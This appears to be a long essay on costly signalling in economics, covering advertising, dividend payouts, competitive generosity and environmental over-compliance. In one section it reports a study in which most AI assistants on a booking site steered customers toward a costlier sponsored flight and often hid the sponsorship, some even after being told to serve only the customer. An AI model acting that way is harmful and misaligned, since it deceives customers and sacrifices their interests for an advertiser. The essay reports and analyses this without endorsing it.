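Advertising can also increase sales in ways unrelated to signalling. Bagwell (2007), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, divides the literature into persuasive, informative and complementary views. On the persuasive view, advertising changes what people want. On the informative view, people learn from it that a product exists, what it costs or, as Nelson argued, that its seller is confident. On the complementary view, people enjoy a product more because of its advertising, as they might enjoy wearing a famous brand. An advertisement may also simply attract attention.

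Each of these could explain why sales rise after a campaign, so the rise alone is not evidence of signalling. A better test would show two groups of buyers the same product, in the same words and position, and tell only one group that the seller paid for the listing. If demand were higher in that group, the most likely reason would be that its members knew about the payment.

If advertising signals quality, it should matter most to people who know least about the product and hardly at all to those who have tried it, whereas persuasion could work on both. In 2001, Daniel Ackerberg used this difference to separate persuasion from information by examining whether experienced customers still responded to advertising. His method could not separate Nelson's indirect information from plain facts, however, because newcomers need both.

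### Labelled restaurants

Sahni and Nair (2020) ran almost exactly the test with the label in *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?*. They worked with Zomato, a restaurant search platform, in 13 cities in India, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and Indonesia. The platform's phone app had no advertising, so the experiment introduced it for more than 600 restaurants that already advertised on the website.

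Their 2016 draft describes how they randomly divided 265,975 users into three groups. The first saw no advertisements. The second saw paid listings that looked like ordinary search results, and the third saw the same listings in the same positions, labelled as advertisements. Users in the third group called the advertised restaurants 77% more often than those in the second.

The draft also gives some reason to doubt that the label merely attracted attention. Paid listings brought more visits to a restaurant's page with or without the label, which mainly increased the share of visitors who then called. The label also had a larger effect on people searching outside their usual city and for restaurants with few ratings, as would be expected if it signalled quality.

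The signal appears to have been accurate. Users who saw the labels shifted towards restaurants with better ratings. When Sahni and Nair looked up 283 restaurants two years later, those that had advertised were rated about 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale than those that hadn't but had the same rating in 2014. More expensive restaurants also advertised more, which fits Milgrom and Roberts's model if good food costs more to make.

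This is the strongest evidence for Nelson's idea, but it comes from one platform in 2014 and measures calls rather than meals. Calls seem a reasonable substitute, since 81% of 1,033 earlier calls examined involved an intention to buy. The label may also have meant something different to users who had never seen advertisements on the app than it would to users of an app full of them.

Other evidence is less favourable. Moshary's *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?* studies an online shop that blocked all sponsored listings for 3% of its visitors. The advertisements took sales from ordinary listings and reduced total transactions on the site. If shoppers generally took sponsorship as a sign of a good product, we might expect them to buy more when they see it. But sponsored listings also push other products down the page, so the experiment cannot rule out a small signalling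 effect.

*Brands' quality levels, prices, and advertising outlays* (1996) compared brands' quality ratings with their prices and advertising across nearly 200 types of product. The link between quality and price was weaker for innovative goods, even though buyers know least about these and a signal should be most useful there. This is fairly weak evidence against price as a general signal of quality, because buyers may already know much of what is in the published ratings.

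### When the buyer is an AI agent

When people let AI agents shop for them, advertising has to persuade the agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated online shop, ACES, to study how these agents choose. Each agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for "a typical person".

The researchers used eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and created 500 random versions of the page for each. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Because the tags were random, hidden differences between the products could not explain a difference in sales.

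The October 2025 version of the paper reports results for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows what would happen to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last row combines two of the paper's estimates.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
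| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Add "Sponsored" and move from the bottom row to the top | About 25% | About 20% | About 11% |

All three models penalised sponsorship. Based on the paper's estimates, a seller would have to cut its price by about 8% to offset the sponsorship tag with Claude, 14% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini. An advertisement could still pay for itself by moving a product up the page, at least with Claude and GPT-4.1. But the seller would be paying for the position, and the tag showing that it had paid would reduce its sales.

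The agents may have learned this suspicion from human writing, in which people often complain about advertisements. It could also be sensible, since every listing showed a rating and a number of reviews, which are better evidence than the label. Sahni and Nair found the largest benefit from the label where there were few ratings. A closer comparison would give agents new products without reviews, in a market where good sellers advertised more, and let them learn from their purchases.

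Platforms may have reason to use advertising in this way. *Advertising as Information for Ranking E-Commerce Search Listings* (Yang, Sahni and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that a new product has too few sales for a platform to assess its quality, and treats advertising as a possible source of information. An AI buyer could do the same if it kept a record of which advertisers had sold it satisfactory products. Such a buyer would also make Nelson's signal more credible by reliably returning to good sellers and dropping bad ones.

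The platform's endorsement influenced the agents' choices far more than the seller's spending did. A seller with the "Overall Pick" tag could raise its price by 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini without losing sales. The tag can be good evidence of quality if the platform checks products and would lose customers by recommending bad ones, but it had this effect in the experiment even though it was assigned at random.

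Sellers could also gain market share by rewording their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI seller a product's features and its competitors' market shares, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing anything. The average gain in market share was 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points with Gemini. A seller with a bad product can buy such a rewrite as cheaply as a seller with a good one, so the AI buyers reward phrasing rather than quality. The same problem arises with AI-written job applications.

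These are all 2025 models, and their preferences can change quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top. The models still favoured endorsed products and disfavoured sponsored ones when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of product data. Telling agents to ignore position hardly helped, but also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick".

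According to Columbia Business School's summary of the research, some models dismissed small differences in price or rating as unimportant or as display errors. A seller that gave up advertising to charge 1% less might therefore gain nothing from some AI buyers.

### When the seller pays the adviser

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 AI models as assistants on a flight-booking site that earned money from advertisers. The site's instructions encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not require it. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model chose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

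Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

This is consistent with the ACES results because the models had different jobs. ACES measured how a buyer interprets advertising, and its agent, which was buying for a customer, counted the "Sponsored" tag against a product. The booking-site experiment measured how far an adviser will follow its employer against the customer's interest. Its model advised a customer on behalf of a company that profited from sponsorship, and its instructions specified which airlines to favour.

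In a second test on the booking site, customers asked to book a particular flight, and models often mentioned a sponsored alternative as well. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Customers cannot draw any conclusion from a payment they don't know about, so undisclosed sponsorship was not a signal to them and Nelson's argument would not apply. The airline was instead paying to influence the model's advice.

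Even if the model disclosed the payment, a commission on each sale could be weak evidence of quality. An airline that pays only when it sells a ticket risks no money upfront, so a commission deters a bad airline only if it exceeds the profit on a customer's first ticket. In the restaurant example, both restaurants would find it worth paying a commission of £5 per customer, but a £10 commission would deter the bad restaurant.

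Instructions changed the behaviour of most models, but not always in the intended direction. GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials even after the researchers told it to consider only the customer's interests.

Customers can also protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test with ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and tried several prompts that a customer without technical skills could type. The most effective, a request of about thirty tokens (word fragments), cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average among the open-source models and to zero among the OpenAI ones. An airline whose sponsorship paid off only when customers did not compare prices could lose that advantage if they typed such a request.

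## Dividends as a signal to investors

When a company pays a dividend or buys back some of its own shares, it gives shareholders cash that it could have put into machines, inventory or research. Few kinds of visible spending reduce reinvestment so directly, yet share prices tend to rise when companies announce larger dividends. One explanation is that managers know more than investors about a company's prospects, and investors treat the dividend as evidence of what the managers know.

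A dividend only moves money from a company to its owners, unlike the price of a watch or an advertisement, which the spender doesn't get back. To explain dividends as a costly signal, economists therefore first had to identify a cost.

### Why a dividend can cost nothing

In 1961 Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani showed that a company's payout policy does not affect its value if there are no taxes or dealing costs, investors know as much as managers, and the company's investment plans are fixed. Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* compares their earlier theorem, that a company's value does not depend on how it raises money, to slicing a pizza, which does not change its size.

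Suppose a company has £100 million in cash and will be worth £1,000 million once it has built a £100 million factory. If it uses the cash to build the factory, its shareholders own a company worth £1,000 million. If it pays the cash out as a dividend, it has to sell £100 million of new shares to build the factory. The original shareholders then own £900 million of the company and have £100 million in cash, so they are as rich either way. Any who didn't want the cash can use it to buy shares.

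A company that pays out cash and does not replace it will grow more slowly, but its owners' wealth can grow just as fast because they can invest the cash elsewhere. *The Modigliani-Miller Theorems* (Pagano, 2005) describes such results as a benchmark that helps to show when payouts do affect value. A dividend makes owners worse off only if one of the conditions behind these results fails.

Managers do not behave as if dividends were irrelevant. John Lintner interviewed managers at 28 companies for a study he published in 1956, and concluded that they aimed to pay out a certain share of earnings in the long run but moved towards it slowly. His model is

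change in dividend = s × (target share × earnings − last year's dividend),

where s is the fraction of the gap that the company closes in a year. Brav, Graham and colleagues (2005), in *Payout policy in the 21st century*, estimated s for American companies. The median was 0.66 for 1950–1964 and 0.22 for 1984–2002. Suppose a company that pays out half its earnings sees them rise from £4 to £6 a share. Its dividend would eventually rise from £2 to £3, but in the first year it would reach £2.66 at the earlier speed and only £2.22 at the later one.

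Managers rarely raise a dividend unless they expect to keep paying it, so investors who know this can learn something from an increase. That would make dividends informative even if nobody intended them as a signal.

### Outside finance and taxes

According to CFA Institute's *Imperfect Information, Dividend Policy, and the Bird in the Hand Fallacy* (1997), Sudipto Bhattacharya's 1979 study was among the first to use signalling theory to explain how managers can credibly inform investors. In his model, a company commits to a dividend before it knows its earnings. If earnings fall short of the dividend, the company has to raise the difference from outside, which is expensive.

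Suppose a strong company's annual profit is equally likely to be anything between zero and £200 million, and a weak company's anything between zero and £100 million. If each promises an annual dividend of £80 million, the strong company will fall short by an average of £16 million a year and the weak one by £32 million. If covering the shortfall with emergency finance costs an extra 25%, the promise costs the strong company an average of £4 million a year and the weak one £8 million.

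Bhattacharya's model also includes taxes on dividends, and companies waste more on signalling when their shareholders plan to sell sooner. In one version, with an interest rate of 10% and taxes as almost the whole cost, signalling uses up about 91% of a company's value if shareholders plan to sell after one year, but about 35% if they plan to sell after 11 years. Shareholders who will sell soon care mostly about the share price, so they are more tempted to exaggerate, and an honest signal has to cost more.

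In Kose John and Joseph Williams's 1985 model, the main cost of signalling with dividends is tax. American shareholders at the time generally paid more tax on dividends than on capital gains. Suppose two companies each need to raise £100 million from new shareholders, after which one will be worth £400 million and the other £320 million. A company has to sell 25% of itself if investors believe it is the better one, and 31.25% if they believe it is the worse one. Being taken for the better company therefore saves the original owners a 6.25% stake, which is worth £25 million in the better company and £20 million in the worse one.

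Now suppose the owners receive a dividend of £55 million and put it back into the company by buying new shares, so that outsiders still supply £100 million. At a tax rate of 40%, the dividend costs the owners £22 million. This cost is the same for the owners of both companies, as it was for the two restaurants that considered an advertising campaign, but only the owners of the better company gain enough to justify it.

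### A strong company that invests too little

Miller and Kevin Rock proposed in 1985 that the cost of signalling with dividends is forgone investment. Suppose investors can see a company's dividend but not its earnings or investment. A strong company has £200 million in cash and a weak one has £150 million. Either can invest £I million in projects that will be worth £20√I million, so the first projects are very profitable and later ones less so. The best amount to invest is £100 million, because each extra pound beyond that produces less than a pound.

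| Company and dividend | Invests | Value of projects | Total value to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, pays 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Weak, pays 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 |
| Weak, pays 100 | 50 | 141 | 241 |
| Strong, pays 140 | 60 | 155 | 295 |
| Weak, pays 140 | 10 | 63 | 203 |

If investors knew everything, the strong company would pay a dividend of £100 million and the weak one £50 million. But suppose half of the shareholders are about to sell, and managers give equal weight to those who sell and those who stay. If investors took a £100 million dividend as proof of strength, the weak company would pay it too. Its departing shareholders would sell at a price that values the company at £300 million, while the company would be worth £241 million to those who stay. The average is about £271 million, compared with £250 million if the weak company paid only £50 million.

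The strong company can stop this by paying a dividend of 140. A weak company that copied it would have almost nothing left to invest, and its owners would get 249 on average, slightly less than if it had been honest. The weak company loses more from the same dividend because it has less cash and must give up better projects to pay it, which is how the model satisfies single crossing.

The strong company has to cut its investment by 40% to prove its strength. It gives up projects worth £45 million that would have cost £40 million, so its owners lose about £5 million. If investors mistook it for the weak company, its owners would get at most about £273 million on average, so being recognised as strong at no cost would be worth about £27 million to them. The waste ratio, which is the loss divided by this value, is roughly 19%.

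The signal harms the company much more than its owners. The company's projects will be worth 155 instead of 200, and it will fall behind a rival that invested in full. Its owners lose less than 2% of their wealth, because they also receive the extra dividend. Selection among companies by size would therefore work against this signal much more strongly than selection among owners by wealth.

The waste also disappears if few shareholders plan to sell. If only one in ten did, a weak company that paid a dividend of 100 would average 247, so it would not do so, and the strong company could invest the full amount.

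### Whether higher dividends predict higher earnings

In all three models, companies that raise their dividends should later earn more than investors had expected. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner (1996), in *Reversal of fortune*, tested this prediction on 145 New York Stock Exchange companies whose annual earnings had fallen after at least nine years of growth. Managers in this position have a strong reason to signal if they believe the fall is temporary. The researchers tried several definitions of a favourable dividend decision and found virtually no evidence that such decisions helped to identify the companies with better earnings ahead. They suggested that managers had been too optimistic as growth faded, and that the dividend increases committed too little cash to be reliable signals.

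A signal that costs little can still be honest, but small dividend increases are a problem for these particular models, in which larger dividends cost more.

Benartzi, Michaely and Thaler (1997), in *Do Changes in Dividends Signal the Future or the Past?*, found that dividend changes mostly reflected past earnings. Companies that raised their dividends had growing earnings in that year and the year before, but no unexpected growth afterwards. Larger increases did not predict higher earnings either. Companies that cut their dividends had falling earnings beforehand and significantly rising earnings afterwards, although a cut is supposed to signal that earnings will be poor.

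One study found that earnings were less likely to fall after a dividend increase. This fits Lintner's account, in which managers raise dividends only once they think an improvement in earnings will last.

The choice of baseline may hide some of the information that dividend changes carry about earnings. Suppose a company raises its dividend in March and its earnings improve from April onwards. A study that compares that calendar year with the next will count most of the improvement as part of the starting point and find no further growth. Ham and co-authors found in 2019 that dividend changes had some power to predict the next quarter's earnings. The earlier results are therefore better evidence that dividend increases are not followed by long-run growth than that they carry no information about earnings.

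### Steadier cash flow

Dividends may instead signal how steady a company's cash flow will be. Michaely, Rossi and Weber (2020), in *Signaling safety*, compared companies in the five years before and after they changed their payouts. A share price can rise because investors expect more cash from the company or because they discount the same cash less heavily. The researchers used a statistical model of returns, profits and valuations to separate news about cash flow from news about discount rates, then measured how much the cash-flow news varied.

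An earlier version, *Signaling Safety* by Rossi, Weber and Michaely (2019), gives the number of announcements of each kind. The dividend announcements are from 1964 to 2013 and the buyback announcements are from 1980 to 2013.

| Announcement | Number in sample | Later change in cash-flow volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Higher dividend | 2,441 | −15% |
| Lower dividend | 2,461 | +7% |
| First dividend | 1,069 | −20% |
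| Omitted dividend | 1,233 | +6% |
| Buyback | 2,662 | −15% |

The dividend figures refer to variance, which is the square of the typical deviation. A 15% fall in variance means the typical surprise is about 8% smaller, a moderate effect. The average level of cash-flow news did not change, which is consistent with the earlier studies.

Michaely and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of Miller and Rock's model in which managers know how steady future cash flow will be. Steady cash flow is valuable when returns to investment diminish. In the example above, a company that can invest 100 every year gets projects worth 200 a year, while one that alternates between investing 50 and 150 gets projects worth an average of 193.

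Some of the details support this explanation. A dividend of a given size should mean more when it comes from a company with low earnings, because that company gives up better projects to pay it. The later fall in volatility was 25% larger for companies with low earnings, and it was also larger for companies that had difficulty raising money. Larger dividend changes came with larger share-price reactions. Taxes do not seem to be the essential cost. Buybacks, which avoid the tax on dividends, preceded similar changes, and the pattern persisted after the United States cut dividend taxes in 2003.

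The researchers also matched companies that raised their dividends with similar companies that made no change, and the 15% fall remained. This rules out a general calming of the market as the cause. But managers who knew that business was becoming steadier might have raised the dividend because they could now afford it, so the result does not show that they sacrificed anything to inform investors.

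Oddly, the volatility of the share price itself did not fall after dividend increases, although earlier research had found that cash-flow news is the main reason individual companies' share prices move. This may be because the two measures use different data, daily returns for one and quarterly figures for the other. But the mismatch means that the finding depends heavily on the statistical method.

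### What managers say they are doing

Brav and colleagues surveyed 384 financial executives and interviewed another 23. Among executives at the 166 public companies that paid dividends, 80% agreed that dividend decisions convey information to investors. Only 4.4% agreed that their companies used dividends to look better than competitors by showing they could bear costs such as expensive outside finance or forgone investment.

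The survey also asked about the cost in each model. The last column covers only 35 companies, the "cash cows", which are profitable and have high credit ratings and low share prices relative to their earnings.

| Reason for paying a dividend | Model | All payers who agreed | Cash cows who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show that the company could raise costly outside capital | Bhattacharya | 17.9% | 29.0% |
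| To show that the shares are worth buying despite dividend taxes | John and Williams | 16.6% | 29.0% |
| To show that the company can pass up some profitable investments | Miller and Rock | 9.0% | 0% |

Executives may not need to understand a signal any more than a peacock does, since investors could reward companies that pay dividends for reasons the executives never consider. The survey is therefore strong evidence against deliberate signalling but weaker evidence against signalling that competition has selected. A bigger problem for the signalling explanation is that growth companies gave it even less support than other companies did, although outsiders probably know least about growth companies.

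The executives did describe sacrifices they would make to avoid a dividend cut. About 94% of dividend payers tried not to reduce the dividend, and 65% would raise outside money for a profitable project before cutting the dividend to fund it. In interviews, managers said they would pass up some profitable investments before making a cut. The cost in Miller and Rock's model, forgone investment, therefore exists, although almost nobody claimed to incur it as a signal.

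Some interviewees came close to describing a separating outcome. If a whole industry runs short of cash, investors assume that a company that cuts its dividend is in lasting trouble. A company with a temporary shortage may therefore keep paying, because a company in worse trouble would find it very expensive to do the same. Brav and colleagues point out that this does not explain why companies start paying dividends.

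Investors get most of their information from sources other than dividends, such as earnings announcements and conversations with analysts. One executive called payout policy a "punctuation mark" at the end of what the company tells outsiders. A dividend is harder to fake than an announcement, because a company that invents its profits will eventually run out of cash to distribute. But audited accounts can provide much the same assurance without taking money out of the business.

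### Restraining managers, or running out of projects

Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that shareholders want payouts because they don't trust managers with free cash flow, the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Managers may prefer to spend it on making the company bigger. If the strong company in the earlier example invested all £200 million, its projects would be worth £283 million. If it invested £100 million and paid out the rest, its owners would have £300 million in projects and cash.

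Full reinvestment gives an owner the fastest growth only while the company's own projects are the best use of the money. The same would be true of an AI agent managing someone else's capital. Its owner might demand regular payments if the agent is good at its present business but likely to waste money on new ones.

Only 13.2% of the dividend payers in Brav and colleagues' survey said that discipline was an important reason for paying. But managers' answers to this question are unreliable, since few would want to admit that they need restraining. A notable minority of the companies interviewed did admit that money could "burn a hole in our pocket".

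According to the life-cycle account, companies start to pay dividends when they mature and good projects become scarce. Managers then have more cash than they can use well, so the account doesn't require shareholders to distrust them. Consistent with this account, established, less risky companies pay most dividends. Maturity could also explain why a company's cash flow becomes steadier after it starts paying.

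The explanations differ most on whether a fast-growing company should pay a dividend. In the original signalling models, such a company has a lot to reveal and should pay one even if this slows its growth somewhat. In Michaely and colleagues' version, it should pay only if its cash flow is becoming steadier. On Jensen's account, it has no reason to pay because its projects absorb all its cash, and on the life-cycle account, it should wait until growth slows. *Good Managers Invest More and Pay Less Dividends* (2007) presents a model in which more productive managers pay lower dividends out of the same amount of cash, so investors should take a high dividend as a bad sign about the manager.

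Fast-growing companies mostly don't pay dividends, which counts against the original signalling models. But the life-cycle account does not explain why managers protect a dividend once they have started it. If dividends were only leftover cash, companies would cut them whenever they found a good project. Buybacks fit that description much better. In the survey, 80% of executives said the availability of good investments was important to their buyback decisions, compared with 48% for dividends.

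### Payouts by companies that invest heavily in AI

Meta and Alphabet both announced their first dividends in 2024, when they were already among the largest companies in the world and had to choose between payouts and investment on a very large scale. Meta's shares rose by about 20% the day after its announcement in February, and Alphabet's rose by about 10% the day after its announcement in April. Each company also reported strong earnings and a large buyback programme at the same time, so the gains cannot be attributed to the dividends alone.

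The two companies' results for the next two years, in billions of dollars, show which payments fell as they built data centres for AI.

| Company and year | Capital spending | Buybacks | Dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2024 | 53 | 62 | 7 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | 91 | 46 | 10 |
| Meta, 2024 | 39 | 30 | 5 |
| Meta, 2025 | 72 | 26 | 5 |

Alphabet and Meta both reduced their buybacks and kept paying dividends, as the executives in the 2005 survey would have expected. Meta kept paying even as it sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. The dividends were small compared with the investment, so they cannot have delayed many data centres. Companies could also invest on this scale without paying dividends. Amazon paid none and bought back no shares in either year, and it spent more on capital equipment than Alphabet or Meta.

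Spending on data centres is reinvestment, but it could still act as a signal in the way Nelson described for advertising. A data centre pays off only if customers use it, so a company that privately expects strong demand has less to lose by building one. But investors could equally suspect managers of wasting free cash flow on a race with rivals.

Share prices have supported both readings. On 29 October 2025, Alphabet and Meta both raised their forecasts of capital spending for the year. The next day Alphabet's shares rose by about 2.5% and Meta's fell by about 11%. Meta had also reported a large one-off tax charge, which complicates the comparison. Alphabet rents out computing capacity through its cloud business, so investors can see orders from outside customers, whereas Meta uses most of its capacity itself.

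In January 2026, Meta forecast capital spending of $115–135 billion for the year, up from $72 billion in 2025. It also forecast unexpectedly high revenue, and this time its shares rose by about 10% the next day. Because investors reacted so differently to the same company within three months, they probably weren't treating heavy spending as a good or bad sign in itself. They seem to have paid more attention to evidence that the spending was bringing in money.

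## Generosity and costly compliance as signals to partners and regulators

Some visible spending benefits people who have no claim on the spender, as when a hunter feeds a whole village or a refinery makes its petrol cleaner than the law requires. If generosity impresses partners as much as waste does, a group whose members compete by giving should outgrow one whose members compete by wasting, because other people can use what is given.

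Companies also hope that good works will impress officials, who can grant a licence or reduce a fine. Evidence about officials is harder to interpret, because a gift may change their opinion of the giver or simply give them a reason to return the favour.

### Why a selfish member might feed the group

*Costly Signaling and Cooperation* (Gintis, Smith and Bowles, 2001) models a group in which nobody can repay a favour later. Each member can provide something useful to everyone else at a loss to themselves, which a selfish member would normally refuse to do. The model then adds a hidden quality, such as strength or skill, that reduces this loss for some members, and lets everyone choose an ally after seeing who gave.

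Suppose that giving away food costs a high-quality member 3 and a low-quality member 12, and that each ally attracted is worth 2. A quarter of the members are high-quality. If only they give, and everyone picks an ally from among the givers, each giver attracts four allies on average, worth 8 in total, for a net gain of 5. A low-quality member who gave would also gain 8 from allies but would have a net loss of 4, and so does better to keep the food.

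Giving signals quality only if high-quality members are neither too rare nor too common, because givers share a limited number of allies. If high-quality members made up less than a sixth of the group, each giver would attract more than six allies, enough that low-quality members would start giving too. If they made up more than two thirds, each giver would attract fewer than one and a half allies, too few to make giving worthwhile. In Frankel and Kartik's model, by contrast, the proportion of bad senders makes no difference, because one sender's reward does not reduce another's.

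If givers have more offspring than other members and those offspring inherit their quality, high-quality members may become so common that honest giving stops. Gintis and colleagues show that it can continue if enough of the givers' offspring turn out to be of low quality.

None of these conditions requires the signal to benefit the group. A member could signal just as honestly by smashing canoes, as long as high-quality members lost less by doing so than others. Gintis and colleagues still expect generous signals to displace destructive ones, partly because someone who is good at providing for the group will often be good at providing for an ally. People may also favour whoever has helped them when they lose nothing by doing so, and free food draws a crowd, so more potential allies see the signal. These arguments are weaker for a company that gives to a distant charity, since its lenders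 and suppliers get nothing from the gift and may never hear of it.

### Competing for partners

In 1998 Gilbert Roberts described how people might try to outdo one another in generosity, which he called competitive altruism. Farmer and Farrelly (2021) describe two stages in which people first watch how others behave and then pair off. The most cooperative choose each other, leaving the less cooperative with less successful partnerships.

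In *Partner choice creates competitive altruism in humans* (2007), Pat Barclay and Robb Willer tested whether people give more when others can choose them as partners. Adults in pairs could each donate up to $10, and the experimenters doubled the donations. A third player then joined one of the two for another game. Depending on the condition, the third player got a random partner without knowing the donations, got a random partner but knew the donations, or knew the donations and chose a partner. People gave most when the third player could choose, so they were apparently competing to be chosen and not just trying to look good. Observers were also more sceptical of generosity when people had something to gain by faking it.

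A larger experiment, reported in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022), found less competition. It used the same three conditions with 2,253 people recruited online. Participants saw one player split 50 cents unfairly with another. Some could spend up to 45 cents of their own to help the victim, while others could spend it to punish the unfair player. Both groups spent more when a future partner would know about it, but letting that partner choose whom to partner with had no clear additional effect.

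The small stakes may explain this. The future partner had 30 cents to entrust to the person selected, and the experimenters tripled any amount sent, so selection was worth at most 90 cents, and only to someone who received the full amount and returned nothing. Everyone already had an even chance of being selected, so making selection certain was worth at most 45 cents. Some onlookers may also have missed the difference between the conditions, since only about half answered every comprehension question correctly.

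Spending was an informative signal even without an escalating contest. Partners usually chose whoever had spent more and entrusted them with more money, and big spenders did return a larger share. Helping was a clearer signal than punishing, because someone who pays to punish a cheat may care about fairness or may enjoy hurting people. Partners gave punishment less weight than help when choosing between two people.

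Generosity can also win a partner without revealing anything about the giver. Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024), in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, had chimpanzees offer grapes to another chimpanzee, which could accept one offer. When two chimpanzees competed, each had about a 57% chance of ending a session with a higher offer than its first, compared with 37% when it had no rival. Average offers were similar because chimpanzees without a rival started higher. The offers were closer to bids than to signals, because the receiver wanted the grapes and did not need to work out what kind of chimpanzee had offered them.

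### Turtles and blankets

The Meriam, who live on islands in the Torres Strait between Australia and New Guinea, hold large public feasts, and some men hunt turtles to supply them. Anthropologists who studied the hunts reported that the hunters were not repaid in kind. The same anthropologists later found that hunters started families earlier and had more children than other men. This looks much like the model of Gintis and colleagues, with the feast's guests as the audience.

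But turtle hunting may not be the cause of a hunter's success with women. Strong, well-connected men might have done well anyway, and they might also have been the ones who could afford a boat. Michael Gurven and Kim Hill argued in 2009 that signalling accounts of men's hunting in general underrate the food it brings to hunters' own families and the help hunters later get from others. Some Meriam men also spearfish, which Gintis and colleagues cite as a display of skill that yields little food. A community can therefore support both useful and nearly useless signals.

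The potlatch of the Kwakiutl of British Columbia, who call themselves the Kwakwaka'wakw, is the usual example of wasteful signalling. A host gave guests blankets, food and other goods to confirm a title or mark an event such as a marriage. In some competitive potlatches, hosts destroyed property, which Gintis and colleagues mention as a signal of wealth that helps nobody.

Anthropologists have disagreed for more than a century about what potlatch hosts were doing. Franz Boas described the gifts as investments that guests had to return with interest. By that account, a host who gave away 1,000 blankets was still wealthy, but most of the wealth was on loan. Edward Curtis replied that Boas had confused potlatch gifts with separate loans. Stuart Piddocke argued in 1965 that potlatches had once moved food from groups with plenty to groups that were short, so generosity in effect insured a host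 against shortage.

Helen Codere argued in 1950 that the destructive contests grew after colonial trade brought in cheap blankets, disease left many titles without heirs and warfare ended. If she was right, the contests are poor evidence of what selection favours over many generations. The anthropologist Lee Cronk warns more generally that not every cost a signaller bears keeps the signal honest. To show that burning a blanket was a signal, an anthropologist would need to know what a poorer host would have gained and lost by doing the same.

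### Ability and commitment

Partners often care more about commitment than about ability. Bringing home a turtle shows that a man can catch turtles, but not that he will share the next one with his ally or still be around next year. A signal of commitment has to be worthwhile for people who intend to keep to the arrangement, and not for anyone else.

Suppose a commune gives each member support worth 15 a year and asks newcomers to hand over possessions worth 100. Someone who plans to stay for 20 years would receive 300 in support, a net gain of 200. Someone who plans to leave after two years would receive only 30 and lose 70 overall. Among newcomers who plan to leave, the rich are no more likely to join than the poor unless the 100 matters less to them. That possibility is a weakness of signals of commitment that people pay for in money.

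Rules about daily life are harder to avoid by paying. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) counted the sacrifices that 83 nineteenth-century American communes demanded of their members, such as giving up alcohol, meat or contact with outsiders. Religious communes demanded more than twice as many sacrifices as secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but among secular communes the number of sacrifices made no clear difference.

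The contrast is hard to explain if sacrifice itself builds trust. One possible explanation is that a believer minds a religious rule much less than an impostor does. If a ban on alcohol and outside friends is a burden of 5 a year to a believer and 20 to an impostor, and the group's support is worth 15, only the believer gains overall. In a secular commune, committed and uncommitted members may have found the rules equally tiresome, so following them would not have shown who was committed. The figures are only correlations, though, and a commune that lasted longer had more time to add rules and leave records of them.

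An experiment with Czech students, *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, avoided that problem. Students first played a game in which four people could each contribute up to 100 crowns to a shared pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. They then chose between a group whose members wasted money to signal that they would contribute and a group without such signals. An expensive signal separated cooperators from the rest more effectively, but students in the group with a cheap signal earned the most, because the expensive signal cost more than students gained from having more cooperative partners.

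### A firm that cleans up before it has to

Companies sometimes do more than the law requires and make sure officials know it. Some may be trying to please customers or persuade the government that it needs no new rule. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, proposed that others do it because they want a new rule.

In Denicolò's model, two firms make the same product with a cheap, dirty process. One firm could use a clean process more efficiently than the other, but the government doesn't know how expensive the clean process is. It would require the process only if it knew that compliance was cheap. The efficient firm can adopt the clean process early, and the government then decides whether to require it of both firms.

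The table shows the efficient firm's profit in one of Denicolò's numerical examples, rescaled so that each firm earns 100 when neither cleans up.

| Situation | If the clean process is cheap | If it is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm cleans up | 100 | 100 |
| Only the efficient firm cleans up | 100 | 56 |
| The law makes both firms clean up | 156 | 127 |

The efficient firm gains from the law in both columns, because the law hurts its rival more. The government therefore has no reason to believe the firm's claim that compliance is cheap. Adopting the process early is more convincing. If the periods before and after the law matter equally, a firm that finds the process expensive would lose 44 by adopting it early and gain only 27 from the law, while a firm that finds it cheap would lose nothing and gain 56.

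That firm also gets a large competitive advantage. When compliance is cheap, the law cuts the rival's profit from 100 to 25, even though the two firms started out equal. Customers pay about 25% more. The public gains overall if each unit sold would have caused pollution damage of at least about a third of the original price. An official who sees a company exceed the standard and then support a stricter one can infer something about the company's costs, but not that it cares about the public.

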